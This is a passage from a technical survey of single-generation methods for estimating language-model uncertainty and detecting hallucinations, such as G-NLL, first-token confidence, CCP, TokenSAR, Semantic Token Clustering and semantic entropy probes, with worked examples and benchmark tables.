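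This holds for each position's contribution but not always for the sum. If "Paris, France" replaces "France's capital is Paris" in the first Paris example and the four answers stay equally likely, the NLL is still 1.39 for every answer, so it has no variance. Two answers now begin with "Paris", which lowers the first token entropy to 1.04 and adds a second uncertain choice, between stopping and adding "France". The sum of token entropies is 1.73 for the two answers that begin with "Paris" and 1.04 for the other two. These sums average to the correct value of 1.39, but no single answer gives it. The cautious wording of Malinin and Gales is therefore safer.

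Their formulas divide each sum by the length of the answer to make long and short outputs comparable. Only the undivided sums converge to the sequence entropy with many samples, although they state that the length-normalized versions do too. If "Unknown" is two tokens and "In" plus a year is three, again counting the end marker, the length-normalized NLL averages 0.89 and the mean token entropy averages 0.91, while the sequence entropy divided by the average length is 1.05. Mean token entropy and EPR therefore do not estimate sequence entropy, even if the software samples the answer correctly, but they may still be good detectors.

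### The case for the most likely string

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that a single-generation method doesn't have to estimate an entropy. They start from the theory of scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the predicted distribution and the outcome that occurs. The rule is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than the true distribution.

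The usual choice is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome:

$$S_{\log}(P, s') = -\log P(s' \mid x)$$

If the outcomes are answers drawn from the model itself, the expected penalty is the sequence entropy. Sequence entropy is therefore the measure of uncertainty that comes from one particular scoring rule, and using a different rule gives a different measure.

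Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score. Let $s^*$ be the most likely string. The penalty is 0 if the outcome is $s^*$ and 1 if it is anything else, so the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{0\text{-}1}] = 1 - P(s^* \mid x)$$

The score depends only on the probability of the most likely string, $s^*$. Using $-\log P(s^* \mid x)$ instead is easier to compute and leaves the ranking of questions unchanged. This quantity is the min-entropy, which is never higher than the sequence entropy.

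The most likely string is too expensive to find exactly, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding and call the resulting score G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \max_v P(v \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer. If greedy decoding misses the most likely string, G-NLL is higher than the min-entropy. Researchers had already used this score as a baseline, and the new contribution is its theoretical justification.

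The full framework has a second term, for epistemic uncertainty, which accounts for what other plausible versions of the model, with different weights, would predict. Aichberger and colleagues drop this term because estimating it would require considering many such models, and they note that it is usually dropped in work on sequence and semantic entropy.

They also argue that the probability of the most likely string is easier to estimate than an entropy. If the strings whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum have a total probability of $P_\epsilon$, then $\log(1/\delta)/P_\epsilon$ samples from the model are enough to find one of them with probability $1-\delta$. For $P_\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is ten samples. Their corresponding bound for sequence entropy is

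$$N \geq \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities of a string. With a range of 20 and a tolerance of 0.5, it requires about 3,000 samples.

The comparison is less decisive than these numbers make it look. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary one, and the bound for entropy assumes the worst case. That bound also applies to entropy over strings, while discrete semantic entropy only requires estimating the shares of a few meanings, which takes far fewer samples. Detection only requires ranking questions correctly, so it can work well even with poor estimates.

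### How G-NLL compares with ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open with six models. Four were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and two were versions of Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. Three of the six were only pre-trained, and the other three were also instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Each model gave both short-phrase and full-sentence answers. The entropy methods used ten samples at a temperature tuned on separate questions, while G-NLL used only the greedy answer, which was also the answer being evaluated.

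There were two ways of grading. One counted a short answer as correct if its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, was above 0.5. The other asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the answer. These are the mean AUROC values over models and question sets:

| Answers and grading | Sequence entropy | Weighted semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
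| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The weighted version uses length-normalized probabilities. G-NLL had the best score in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading, and its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in five. After discarding the most uncertain fifth of the answers, 72.9% of the rest were correct with G-NLL and 71.8% with discrete semantic entropy. The improvement is small, but G-NLL needs about a tenth of the computation for generation and no clustering.

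Part of G-NLL's lead on short phrases may come from the grading. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that the NLL gives longer answers higher uncertainty, while word-overlap measures tend to mark longer answers as wrong. This shared bias can inflate the AUROC. Under the usual F1 rules, which ignore articles, "The capital is Paris" scores 0.5 against the reference "Paris" and counts as an error. It is also likely to have a higher NLL than "Paris" alone. G-NLL's lead over the better version of semantic entropy was 0.018 with word overlap and 0.010 with a model as judge, which fits this explanation, though some of the lead remains.

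The results for full sentences are harder to interpret because G-NLL's higher average comes from the three pre-trained models, where it scored 0.64 and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.60. For the three instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, discrete semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.61 to G-NLL's 0.60. For the largest instruction-tuned model, at least one version of semantic entropy beat G-NLL on all three tasks.

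All the methods also did surprisingly badly on sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.79 on such answers in the *Nature* experiments, which included the same three question sets. The models and graders were different, but the gap is so large that I hesitate to draw strong conclusions about sentence-length answers from either method's score here.

In theory, G-NLL should work better the closer the chosen string is to the most likely one. On TriviaQA, Aichberger and colleagues found that the NLL of a greedy answer was much better for detecting hallucinations than that of a randomly sampled one. A service that normally samples its answers would therefore have to generate a greedy one as well, which doubles the computation.

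Beam search should find an even more probable answer, because it develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. With five beams, the AUROC rose very slightly on short phrases but fell from 0.62 to 0.57 on full sentences, below discrete semantic entropy at 0.58. The comparison is imperfect because beam search also changed the answers being evaluated, but it gives little support to the idea that finding a more probable sentence yields a better measure of uncertainty.

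### The case against length normalization

Aichberger and colleagues also tested a length-normalized G-NLL. The plain version did better in all 18 combinations, by 0.004 to 0.015 on short phrases and by 0.02 to 0.12 on full sentences.

They attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the effect of the few tokens that matter. Suppose a model writes a sentence about sotorasib in which ten tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that decides between G12C and G12D has a probability of 0.5. The NLL is 0.79, of which the deciding token contributes 0.69, but the length-normalized NLL is 0.07. If the model gives the same answer in two tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the NLL is 0.70 and the length-normalized NLL is 0.35. The model is equally unsure about the mutation in both cases, but averaging makes the sentence look more certain because its score is about a fifth of the short answer's.

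Summing has the opposite weakness. It preserves uncertainty about the facts, but it also adds up every small uncertainty about wording. A sentence of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has an NLL of 1.03, more than either of the answers about sotorasib, even if the model was only choosing between synonyms. The experiments suggest that dilution was the bigger problem for these models and questions, but it may not be in other cases, particularly when answers vary a lot in length.

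The result also applies only to scores from one answer. In the same experiments, length normalization raised the average AUROC of sequence entropy from 0.677 to 0.689 and that of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703, possibly because it limits the influence of a single long, improbable sample, which can otherwise dominate an average over ten samples.

### Strings and meanings under both scoring rules

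The argument from scoring rules justifies a different measure of uncertainty over strings. It does not show that G-NLL estimates semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they acknowledge that G-NLL "does not explicitly account for semantics".

A measure of this kind depends on two separate choices, which are the scoring rule and whether the outcomes are strings or meanings. The table gives the four resulting measures for three distributions, with the zero-one measures as negative logarithms:

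| The model's answers | Logarithmic, strings (sequence entropy) | Logarithmic, meanings (semantic entropy) | Zero-one, strings (min-entropy) | Zero-one, meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Four equally likely wordings of "Paris" | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Four equally likely cities | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Replacing semantic entropy with G-NLL changes the scoring rule from logarithmic to zero-one and also applies it to strings instead of meanings. The theory supports the first change, or at least shows that the zero-one score is as legitimate as the logarithmic one. It gives no reason for the second, which is made to save computation, because finding the most likely string needs one generation and finding the most likely meaning needs several. Aichberger and colleagues make the same point about the measure in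 the last column, and they leave open whether it can be approximated efficiently.

The min-entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on semantic entropy. For the four wordings of "Paris", the min-entropy is 1.39 and the semantic entropy is zero. For a model that gives one answer with probability 0.5 and fifty others with probability 0.01 each, all different in meaning, the min-entropy is 0.69 and the semantic entropy is 2.65. Inferring semantic entropy from G-NLL therefore requires further assumptions about how the model words its answers.

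A weakness of the zero-one score is that it is proper but not strictly proper. The true distribution has the lowest expected penalty, but so does any forecast with the same most likely string. The resulting measure ignores how probability is distributed among the other strings, so a model that splits its probability between two answers can get the same score as one that spreads it over fifty-one.

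G-NLL can still detect errors well, for reasons that have little to do with the choice of scoring rule. The short answers in these experiments probably varied little in wording, so strings are a reasonable stand-in for meanings. G-NLL also has no sampling error and rarely produces ties. When all ten samples have the same meaning, discrete semantic entropy is zero, but G-NLL still separates an answer with a probability of 0.95 from one with 0.6. G-NLL also scores the answer that the grader checks, while semantic entropy gives one score to the question.

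The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because Aichberger and colleagues report how well each method detects errors but not how closely G-NLL agrees with semantic entropy on individual questions. A useful test would be questions that a model always answers correctly but in many different wordings. G-NLL should be high on these questions, while semantic entropy should be low if the clustering works.

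## First-token confidence and token scores that account for meaning

In a short factual answer, one token position often matters far more than the rest. Once a model starts to answer "Who wrote Hamlet?" with a name, the remaining tokens mostly complete that name. Gabriel and Wang therefore based their score, first-token confidence, on a single position. Other researchers use every position but try to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording.

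### Computing first-token confidence

The program works from one greedy answer:

1. It finds the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and literal prefixes such as "Answer:".
2. It takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.
3. It computes the entropy of the rescaled probabilities $\tilde p_i$ and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

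$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde p_i \log \tilde p_i, \qquad \varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

The confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if 100 tokens are equally likely. With two equally likely tokens, it is 1 − 0.69/4.61, or 0.85. Most values will therefore be high, and a confidence of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. The high values do not harm detection, because the conversion only reverses the order of the entropies.

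### When the first token determines the meaning

Let $F$ be the first token of an answer and $C$ its meaning. The chain rule of entropy gives

$$H(C) = H(F) + H(C \mid F) - H(F \mid C)$$

The left side is semantic entropy, and first-token confidence measures $H(F)$, apart from the cut-off at 100 tokens. $H(C \mid F)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after the first token, and $H(F \mid C)$ is the variation in first tokens among answers that mean the same. If every meaning has exactly one first token and no two meanings share one, both of these terms are zero and first-token entropy equals semantic entropy.

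The sotorasib question violates the second condition. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" start with the same token, so if a model gives each answer half the time, the first-token entropy is zero and the confidence is 1, but the semantic entropy is 0.69. The first condition fails when a model answers another question with "UK" half the time and "Britain" the other half. The first-token entropy is then 0.69 and the confidence is 0.85, but the semantic entropy is zero, so first-token confidence ranks the two questions in the wrong order.

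Different answers often begin with the same token. Many titles begin with "The", which the skipping rule does not cover, many people share a first name, and some tokenizers split years into pieces, so 1998 and 1999 start with the same token. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) measured a related effect in English stories by comparing the entropy of a word's first token with a sampling estimate of the entropy over whole words. The whole-word entropy was consistently higher, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, which is a problem for question answering because most answers are nouns.

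### The study on PopQA and TriviaQA

Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions. They prompted the models to answer in as few words as possible, without explanations. A larger Qwen model graded the greedy answers.

For comparison, they drew ten more answers per question at temperature 0.7 and used DeBERTa to cluster them with the greedy answer. Their main baseline, semantic agreement, is the share of the ten samples that fall into the greedy answer's cluster.

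| Model and question set | Correct answers | Semantic agreement, AUROC | First-token confidence, AUROC | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 27% | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 25% | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 19% | 0.867 | 0.895 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 64% | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 62% | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.54 |
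| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 52% | 0.741 | 0.772 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 42% | 0.793 | 0.820 | 0.67 |

First-token confidence scored higher in all six combinations, but the difference was statistically significant in only three: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. Without Mistral on PopQA, the average lead falls from 0.027 to 0.018. Gabriel and Wang accordingly say that their score matches semantic agreement, not that it is uniformly better. First-token confidence needs one generation instead of eleven and no entailment model.

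The study tested semantic agreement, not semantic entropy. Suppose five of the ten samples agree with the greedy answer. Semantic agreement is 0.5 whether the other five all give the same alternative or five different ones, but the discrete semantic entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. Semantic agreement estimates the probability of only one meaning, so it is closer to the zero-one score over meanings than to an entropy.

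The mean correlation of 0.67 therefore measures how closely first-token confidence tracks agreement, not semantic entropy. Even that relationship is moderate, since a straight-line prediction of one score from the other would explain about 45% of the variance. Some of the correlation may also arise only because both scores tend to be lower for wrong answers. Gabriel and Wang did not control for correctness here, although they did when they checked whether first-token confidence merely reflects answer length (it mostly doesn't, though a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA).

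They also combined the two scores with logistic regression, which raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone. They conclude that semantic agreement adds little. But first-token confidence beat semantic agreement by only 0.027, so it seems inconsistent to count that difference and dismiss the 0.021. For Mistral on TriviaQA, where the correlation was lowest, the combination added 0.045.

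The sampling settings probably put semantic agreement at a disadvantage. With ten samples, it can take only eleven values, which produces many ties, and the low temperature produces more. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the chance that all ten samples are the more likely answer is 11% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 0.7. First-token confidence uses the original probabilities and has no sampling error. Another baseline counted how many samples shared the greedy answer's first word, which is roughly a sampled version of first-token confidence. Its mean AUROC was only 0.752, which suggests that the sampling matters.

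Another baseline counted the samples that matched the greedy answer's full text, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. Its mean AUROC was 0.791, almost the same as the 0.793 for agreement in meaning. Clustering by meaning therefore helped little on these questions, presumably because the very short answers could not be worded in many different ways. Any score from token probabilities should do well on such short answers, and the result may not carry over to full sentences or to answers that follow a chain of reasoning.

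The study also does not show whether first-token confidence works better than a score for the whole answer. Gabriel and Wang did not test the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, which takes no more computation and would reflect the split between G12C and G12D.

### The first token of a hallucinated span

Longer texts also provide evidence that most of the signal is at the start of an error. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of responses that models wrote from supplied material, for tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. People have marked the hallucinated spans in these responses. Snel and Oh recovered the logits for responses from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by position in the marked span and tested how well various scores separated each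 group from tokens outside the spans.

Token entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span with all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. A natural explanation is that the model is uncertain when it chooses a false name or number, but the rest of the phrase follows predictably from that choice.

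Some of the difference may arise because hallucinated spans probably often start where a new name, number or phrase begins, and a model has many options there even when it's right. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with ordinary tokens, many of which complete a word or a fixed phrase. A stricter test, which they did not run, would compare them with the first tokens of correct facts. The signal in their study also varied heavily between responses.

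*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar jump. Across 1,136 hallucinated spans of at least three tokens, average entropy rose from 1.18 just before the span to 1.66 at its start.

An AUROC of 0.8 is still not enough for a practical alarm. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors that read a RAGTruth response token by token and must raise an alarm soon after a hallucination begins. They used 33 signals per token, including token probabilities and the output of an entailment model. When set to give an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, every detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucination starts. The best ones took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the starts they caught, while the average hallucinated span is only about 11 tokens long. In this data, a hallucination starts after about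 4 in every 1,000 correct tokens, so a user would see roughly ten false alarms for every one or two correct ones.

First-token confidence assumes that the answer starts at the first token, so it doesn't require finding the right position. In a paragraph, a program has to score every position, and many tokens are uncertain only because the same meaning could be worded differently.

### Claim-Conditioned Probability

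Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three things a model may be uncertain about when it chooses the next word of a biography. It may be unsure which kind of fact to mention, such as a person's field of study or year of graduation. It may be unsure which of several synonyms to use. Or it may be unsure of the fact itself. Only the last kind is a reason to doubt the text, and their score, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to isolate it:

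1. A language model splits the finished text into separate claims, and the program matches each claim to the words that express it.
2. For each word, the program takes the ten most likely alternatives at that position, including the word itself. Where a word has several tokens, a beam search completes the alternatives.
3. The program substitutes each alternative, cuts the claim off after it, and has an entailment model compare the result with the original.
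4. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same fact in other words. One that contradicts it counts as a different version of the fact. The program discards neutral alternatives, on the assumption that they would have started a different kind of claim.
5. The score for the word is the probability of the entailing alternatives as a share of all those that entail or contradict:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

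6. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its word scores. Function words such as "the" always score 1.

Suppose a model continues "Her father was a" with "doctor" (probability 0.4), and the alternatives are "wealthy" (0.3), "physician" (0.2) and "lawyer" (0.1). The entailment model should accept "physician", reject "lawyer" as a contradiction and label "wealthy" neutral. CCP is then (0.4 + 0.2)/(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.86, although the probability of "doctor" is only 0.4. In the sotorasib example, "G12D" contradicts "G12C", so CCP would be 0.5, reflecting a split that first-token confidence misses.

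Fadeeva and colleagues had several models write biographies of 100 famous people and used FactScore, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia, to label the claims. These are the AUROC values for the English texts:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the claim's words | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
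| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest for every model, but its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.71. Part of the reason is that the labels came from FactScore, which agreed with human annotators on only 77% of the claims they checked. On 100 hand-labelled claims, CCP reached 0.78 and FactScore itself 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores can compete with a fact-checker that has outside knowledge, but with only 100 claims, most of them true, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. CCP also scored highest on Chinese, Arabic and Russian biographies, sometimes by only 0.01.

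CCP needs an entailment model but no extra answers. In these experiments, GPT-4 also split the text into claims. Excluding that step, CCP added 8% to the running time with a 350-million-parameter entailment model and 3% with a 22-million-parameter model, which worked about as well. Fadeeva and colleagues also found that giving the entailment model more context than the claim itself lowered the AUROC by over 0.07.

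### Detecting contradictions without an entailment model

Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, measured a much larger slowdown from CCP, which added 46% to generation time on a graphics processor and up to 369% on an ordinary one. They replaced the entailment model with word statistics. For each token, their program looks up the few tokens that appear most often directly before or after it in Wikipedia. Two candidates with the same typical neighbours can stand in for each other, so the program treats them as contradictory. For example, "699" and "499" would contradict each other after "$1,". "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so the program treats a choice between them as harmless.

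The program treats similarity of use as a sign of contradiction, although synonyms also appear in similar places. Dentan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of synonyms and found that they had much lower contradiction scores than related words with different meanings. The program then combines the contradiction scores with the token probabilities in a matrix and takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, as kernel language entropy does for whole answers.

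Dentan and colleagues tested the method on 9,359 claims by 16 models in four languages, taken from the benchmarks Mu-SHROOM and *MUCH* (2025). CCP still had the highest AUROC. The new method was slightly behind, but it added only 5.6% to the generation time and needed no graphics processor. Among the most suspicious claims, up to the point where a method had found a fifth of all errors, the new method's average precision was 78%, compared with 69% for CCP. They chose the settings on the same claims, but they report that the balance of accuracy and speed held up on 19,884 further claims without retuning.

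One of their ablations indicates that most of the signal was already in the token probabilities. Using these alone, which amounts to ordinary token entropy, gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.452. Adding the contradiction scores, which supply the information about meaning, raised it to between 0.457 and 0.476, depending on the number of neighbours considered. Contradiction scores alone gave about 0.40 or lower.

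### TokenSAR

In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) weight each token by how much it contributes to the meaning of the answer, without examining the alternatives. Asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, a model may answer "density of an object", in which only "density" matters. An ordinary token score would count uncertainty about "of" as much as uncertainty about "density". In an analysis of answers from a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

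To measure the relevance of a token $z_i$, the program deletes it and checks how much the answer changes. A sentence-similarity model, based on RoBERTa, compares the question and full answer with the question and shortened answer. It returns a similarity $g$ between 0 and 1, and the relevance is $R_i = 1 - g$. The program divides each relevance by the total and uses the results as weights:

$$\text{TokenSAR}(s) = -\sum_i \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n} \log P(z_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

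TokenSAR equals the length-normalized NLL if all tokens are equally relevant. Its weights are meant to keep averaging from diluting the NLL of the most relevant tokens. For the eleven-token sentence about sotorasib, the length-normalized NLL was only 0.07, but TokenSAR is 0.35 if the deciding token gets half of the total weight.

Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, with five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, a negligible improvement over the 0.675 of sequence entropy, which uses no relevance weights. Semantic entropy had a mean of 0.653. They obtained a much better result, 0.727, with a different score that compares the sampled answers with each other, but that score cannot be computed from a single answer.

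Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, tested TokenSAR as a single-generation method on 18 combinations of six models and three question sets. It did worse than unweighted length-normalized NLL in 17 combinations and tied in the other. The short answers had few irrelevant tokens to discount, and deleting part of a name may be a poor measure of how much that part matters. The weights could be more useful on longer answers.

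TokenSAR also doesn't account for whether the alternatives to a token would have changed the answer's meaning, which is what semantic entropy depends on. It weights each token by how much meaning that token carries. If a model writes "doctor" with probability 0.6 and would otherwise have written "physician", deleting "doctor" changes the meaning completely, so the token gets a large weight and the answer looks uncertain, even though both words mean the same thing here.

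### Semantic Token Clustering

Cao and colleagues presented a method at the computational-linguistics conference EACL in March 2026 that pools the probability of tokens with similar meanings. Most of the work is done once per model, before anyone asks a question. A language model stores two vectors for each token in its vocabulary, one for reading the token and one for predicting it. The method joins the two vectors and sorts the tokens into 16,000 clusters by similarity. One cluster from Llama 3 contains "TV", "television" and "televis", and another contains "plane", "airplane" and "aircraft". The clustering leaves out function words and numerals, since "7" and "8" have similar vectors but are not interchangeable.

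When the model answers a question, the program adds up the probabilities of two groups of tokens at each position. The first consists of the tokens in the same cluster as the one that the model wrote. The second consists of any tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text, because the model could have written the same words in different pieces. With $\mathcal{T}_i$ as the combined set at position $i$, the uncertainty is

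$$S(x, y) = 1 - \prod_i \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_i} P(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Suppose a model writes "television" with probability 0.5 and the alternatives are "TV" (0.3), "tele" (0.1) and "radio" (0.1). Pooling "television", "TV" and "tele" gives a probability of 0.9, so this position adds much less uncertainty than it would at 0.5. Without pooling, the score would be one minus the probability of the greedy answer, which ranks answers in the same order as G-NLL.

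Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the greedy answers. Semantic entropy had five samples at temperature 0.5. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models for two of the question sets:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | 0.701 | 0.856 |
| Length-normalized NLL | 0.721 | 0.872 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.753 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 0.833 |
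| CCP | 0.788 | 0.883 |
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 |

Pooling raised the AUROC over that of the unpooled probability by 0.041 on Natural Questions (the source of NQ-Open) and by 0.016 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, this moved the score from below semantic entropy's to above it. On TriviaQA, the unpooled probability already scored well above semantic entropy, so most of the lead there doesn't come from accounting for meaning. Semantic entropy may also have scored lower because it was computed from few samples at a low temperature.

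Semantic Token Clustering beat CCP in ten of these twelve combinations, though never by more than 0.014. On Natural Questions, CCP added roughly 60% to 130% to the time taken to generate answers, depending on the model, while Semantic Token Clustering added less than 3%. Its initial clustering took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes per model. The method needs no other model, but it does need access to the token vectors, which commercial services don't normally provide.

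The clusters don't depend on context. A word with two senses belongs to only one cluster, and words in the same cluster may differ in ways that matter for some questions. "Plane" and "aircraft" are usually interchangeable, but not if the question is which general term covers both planes and helicopters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem of words with several senses, but argue that a model rarely assigns much probability to a token whose meaning doesn't fit the context.

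### Branches the model never wrote

CCP and Semantic Token Clustering judge an alternative by a single word or token, without generating the answer that would follow. This matters when answers differ in structure. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra", a single token with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 belongs to "The", and the model is certain of every token after that. One such model would continue to "The capital is Canberra", and another to "The capital is Sydney".

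| Score | Alternative would have been Canberra | Alternative would have been Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.67 |
| First-token entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CCP uncertainty | 0 | 0 |
| TokenSAR | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.40 | 0.40 |

CCP discards "The" as neutral, which is right in the first case but misses a real conflict in the second. Semantic Token Clustering treats "The" as a different meaning, which is right in the second case but raises a false alarm in the first. Better entailment models or clusters would not help, because the model computes the same probabilities while writing "Canberra" in both cases. The cases differ only in the distributions that follow "The", which the model computes only if it writes "The", so no formula that uses only the probabilities along the written answer can get both cases right.

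*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes a method that deliberately searches for answers with different meanings, which ordinary sampling finds only by chance. The method starts from one answer and scores each token by how much it contributes to the meaning, and each possible replacement by how much it would change that meaning. It then makes a promising replacement and has the model write the rest of the new answer. Each new answer requires another generation.

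## Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

A language model computes each next-token distribution from a hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers. Hidden states at earlier positions also influence every later token, so a hidden state can contain information about the rest of the answer that the next-token distribution doesn't show. For example, when a model writes "Canberra", its hidden states might reveal which city it would have named if it had begun with "The", which the token probabilities don't show. Kossen and colleagues used this idea to build semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that take one hidden state and predict whether the question has high or low semantic entropy.

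### Training a probe

1. The model answers a training question with greedy decoding, and the program stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the program computes the discrete semantic entropy of these answers.
3. Once it has done this for every training question, the program chooses a threshold and labels each question high or low.
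4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the hidden state $h$.

The output of the probe is the estimated probability that the question belongs to the high group:

$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For Llama 2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, that makes 4,097 numbers per layer. Scoring a new question takes one weighted sum, so it adds almost no computation.

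The sampling happens only during training. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions, which required 20,000 sampled answers. A service that computed semantic entropy directly would need the same number of samples for its first 2,000 user questions. The training questions don't need reference answers, because the labels come from the variation among the model's own answers.

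To set the threshold $\gamma$, the program minimizes the variation within the two groups. With $H_j$ as the semantic entropy of question $j$ and $\bar H$ as the mean of each group, it looks for the smallest value of

$$\sum_{j:\,H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3. Splitting them between 0.3 and 1.5 gives a total squared difference from the group means of 0.4. Moving the split one question down raises the total to 2.3, and moving it one question up raises it to 1.6.

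The split discards all differences within a group. The questions at 1.5 and 2.3 get the same label, although an entropy of 2.3 means that all ten answers differed. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the entropy is above the threshold, so two questions clearly above it should both score near 1, however far apart their entropies are. The threshold also depends on the training questions, so "high" may mean something different for another question set.

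Kossen and colleagues sorted semantic entropy into two groups, high and low, partly because they wanted to predict whether answers were right or wrong, which is also a binary problem. They tried soft labels, which keep some of the differences in entropy within each group, but early results showed no improvement. Splitting the questions into equal halves by entropy worked almost as well as using the optimized threshold.

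### Before the answer and at its end

Kossen and colleagues probed the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which takes one forward pass, and at the last token of the greedy answer before the end marker, which requires generating one answer. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so the prompt should in principle be enough. The answer may still help, for example if the hidden state reflects that the model has just produced an improbable name. In their experiments, probes at the end of the answer tracked semantic entropy slightly better than probes on the prompt.

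A probe can work before the first token, possibly because hidden states at the end of a prompt already contain information about the content of the coming answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) supports this explanation. It gave instruction-tuned models open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and found that they committed to a single topic before their first output token. However, the test used only eight pairs of prompts, and none of them asked for a fact.

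### How well the probes track semantic entropy

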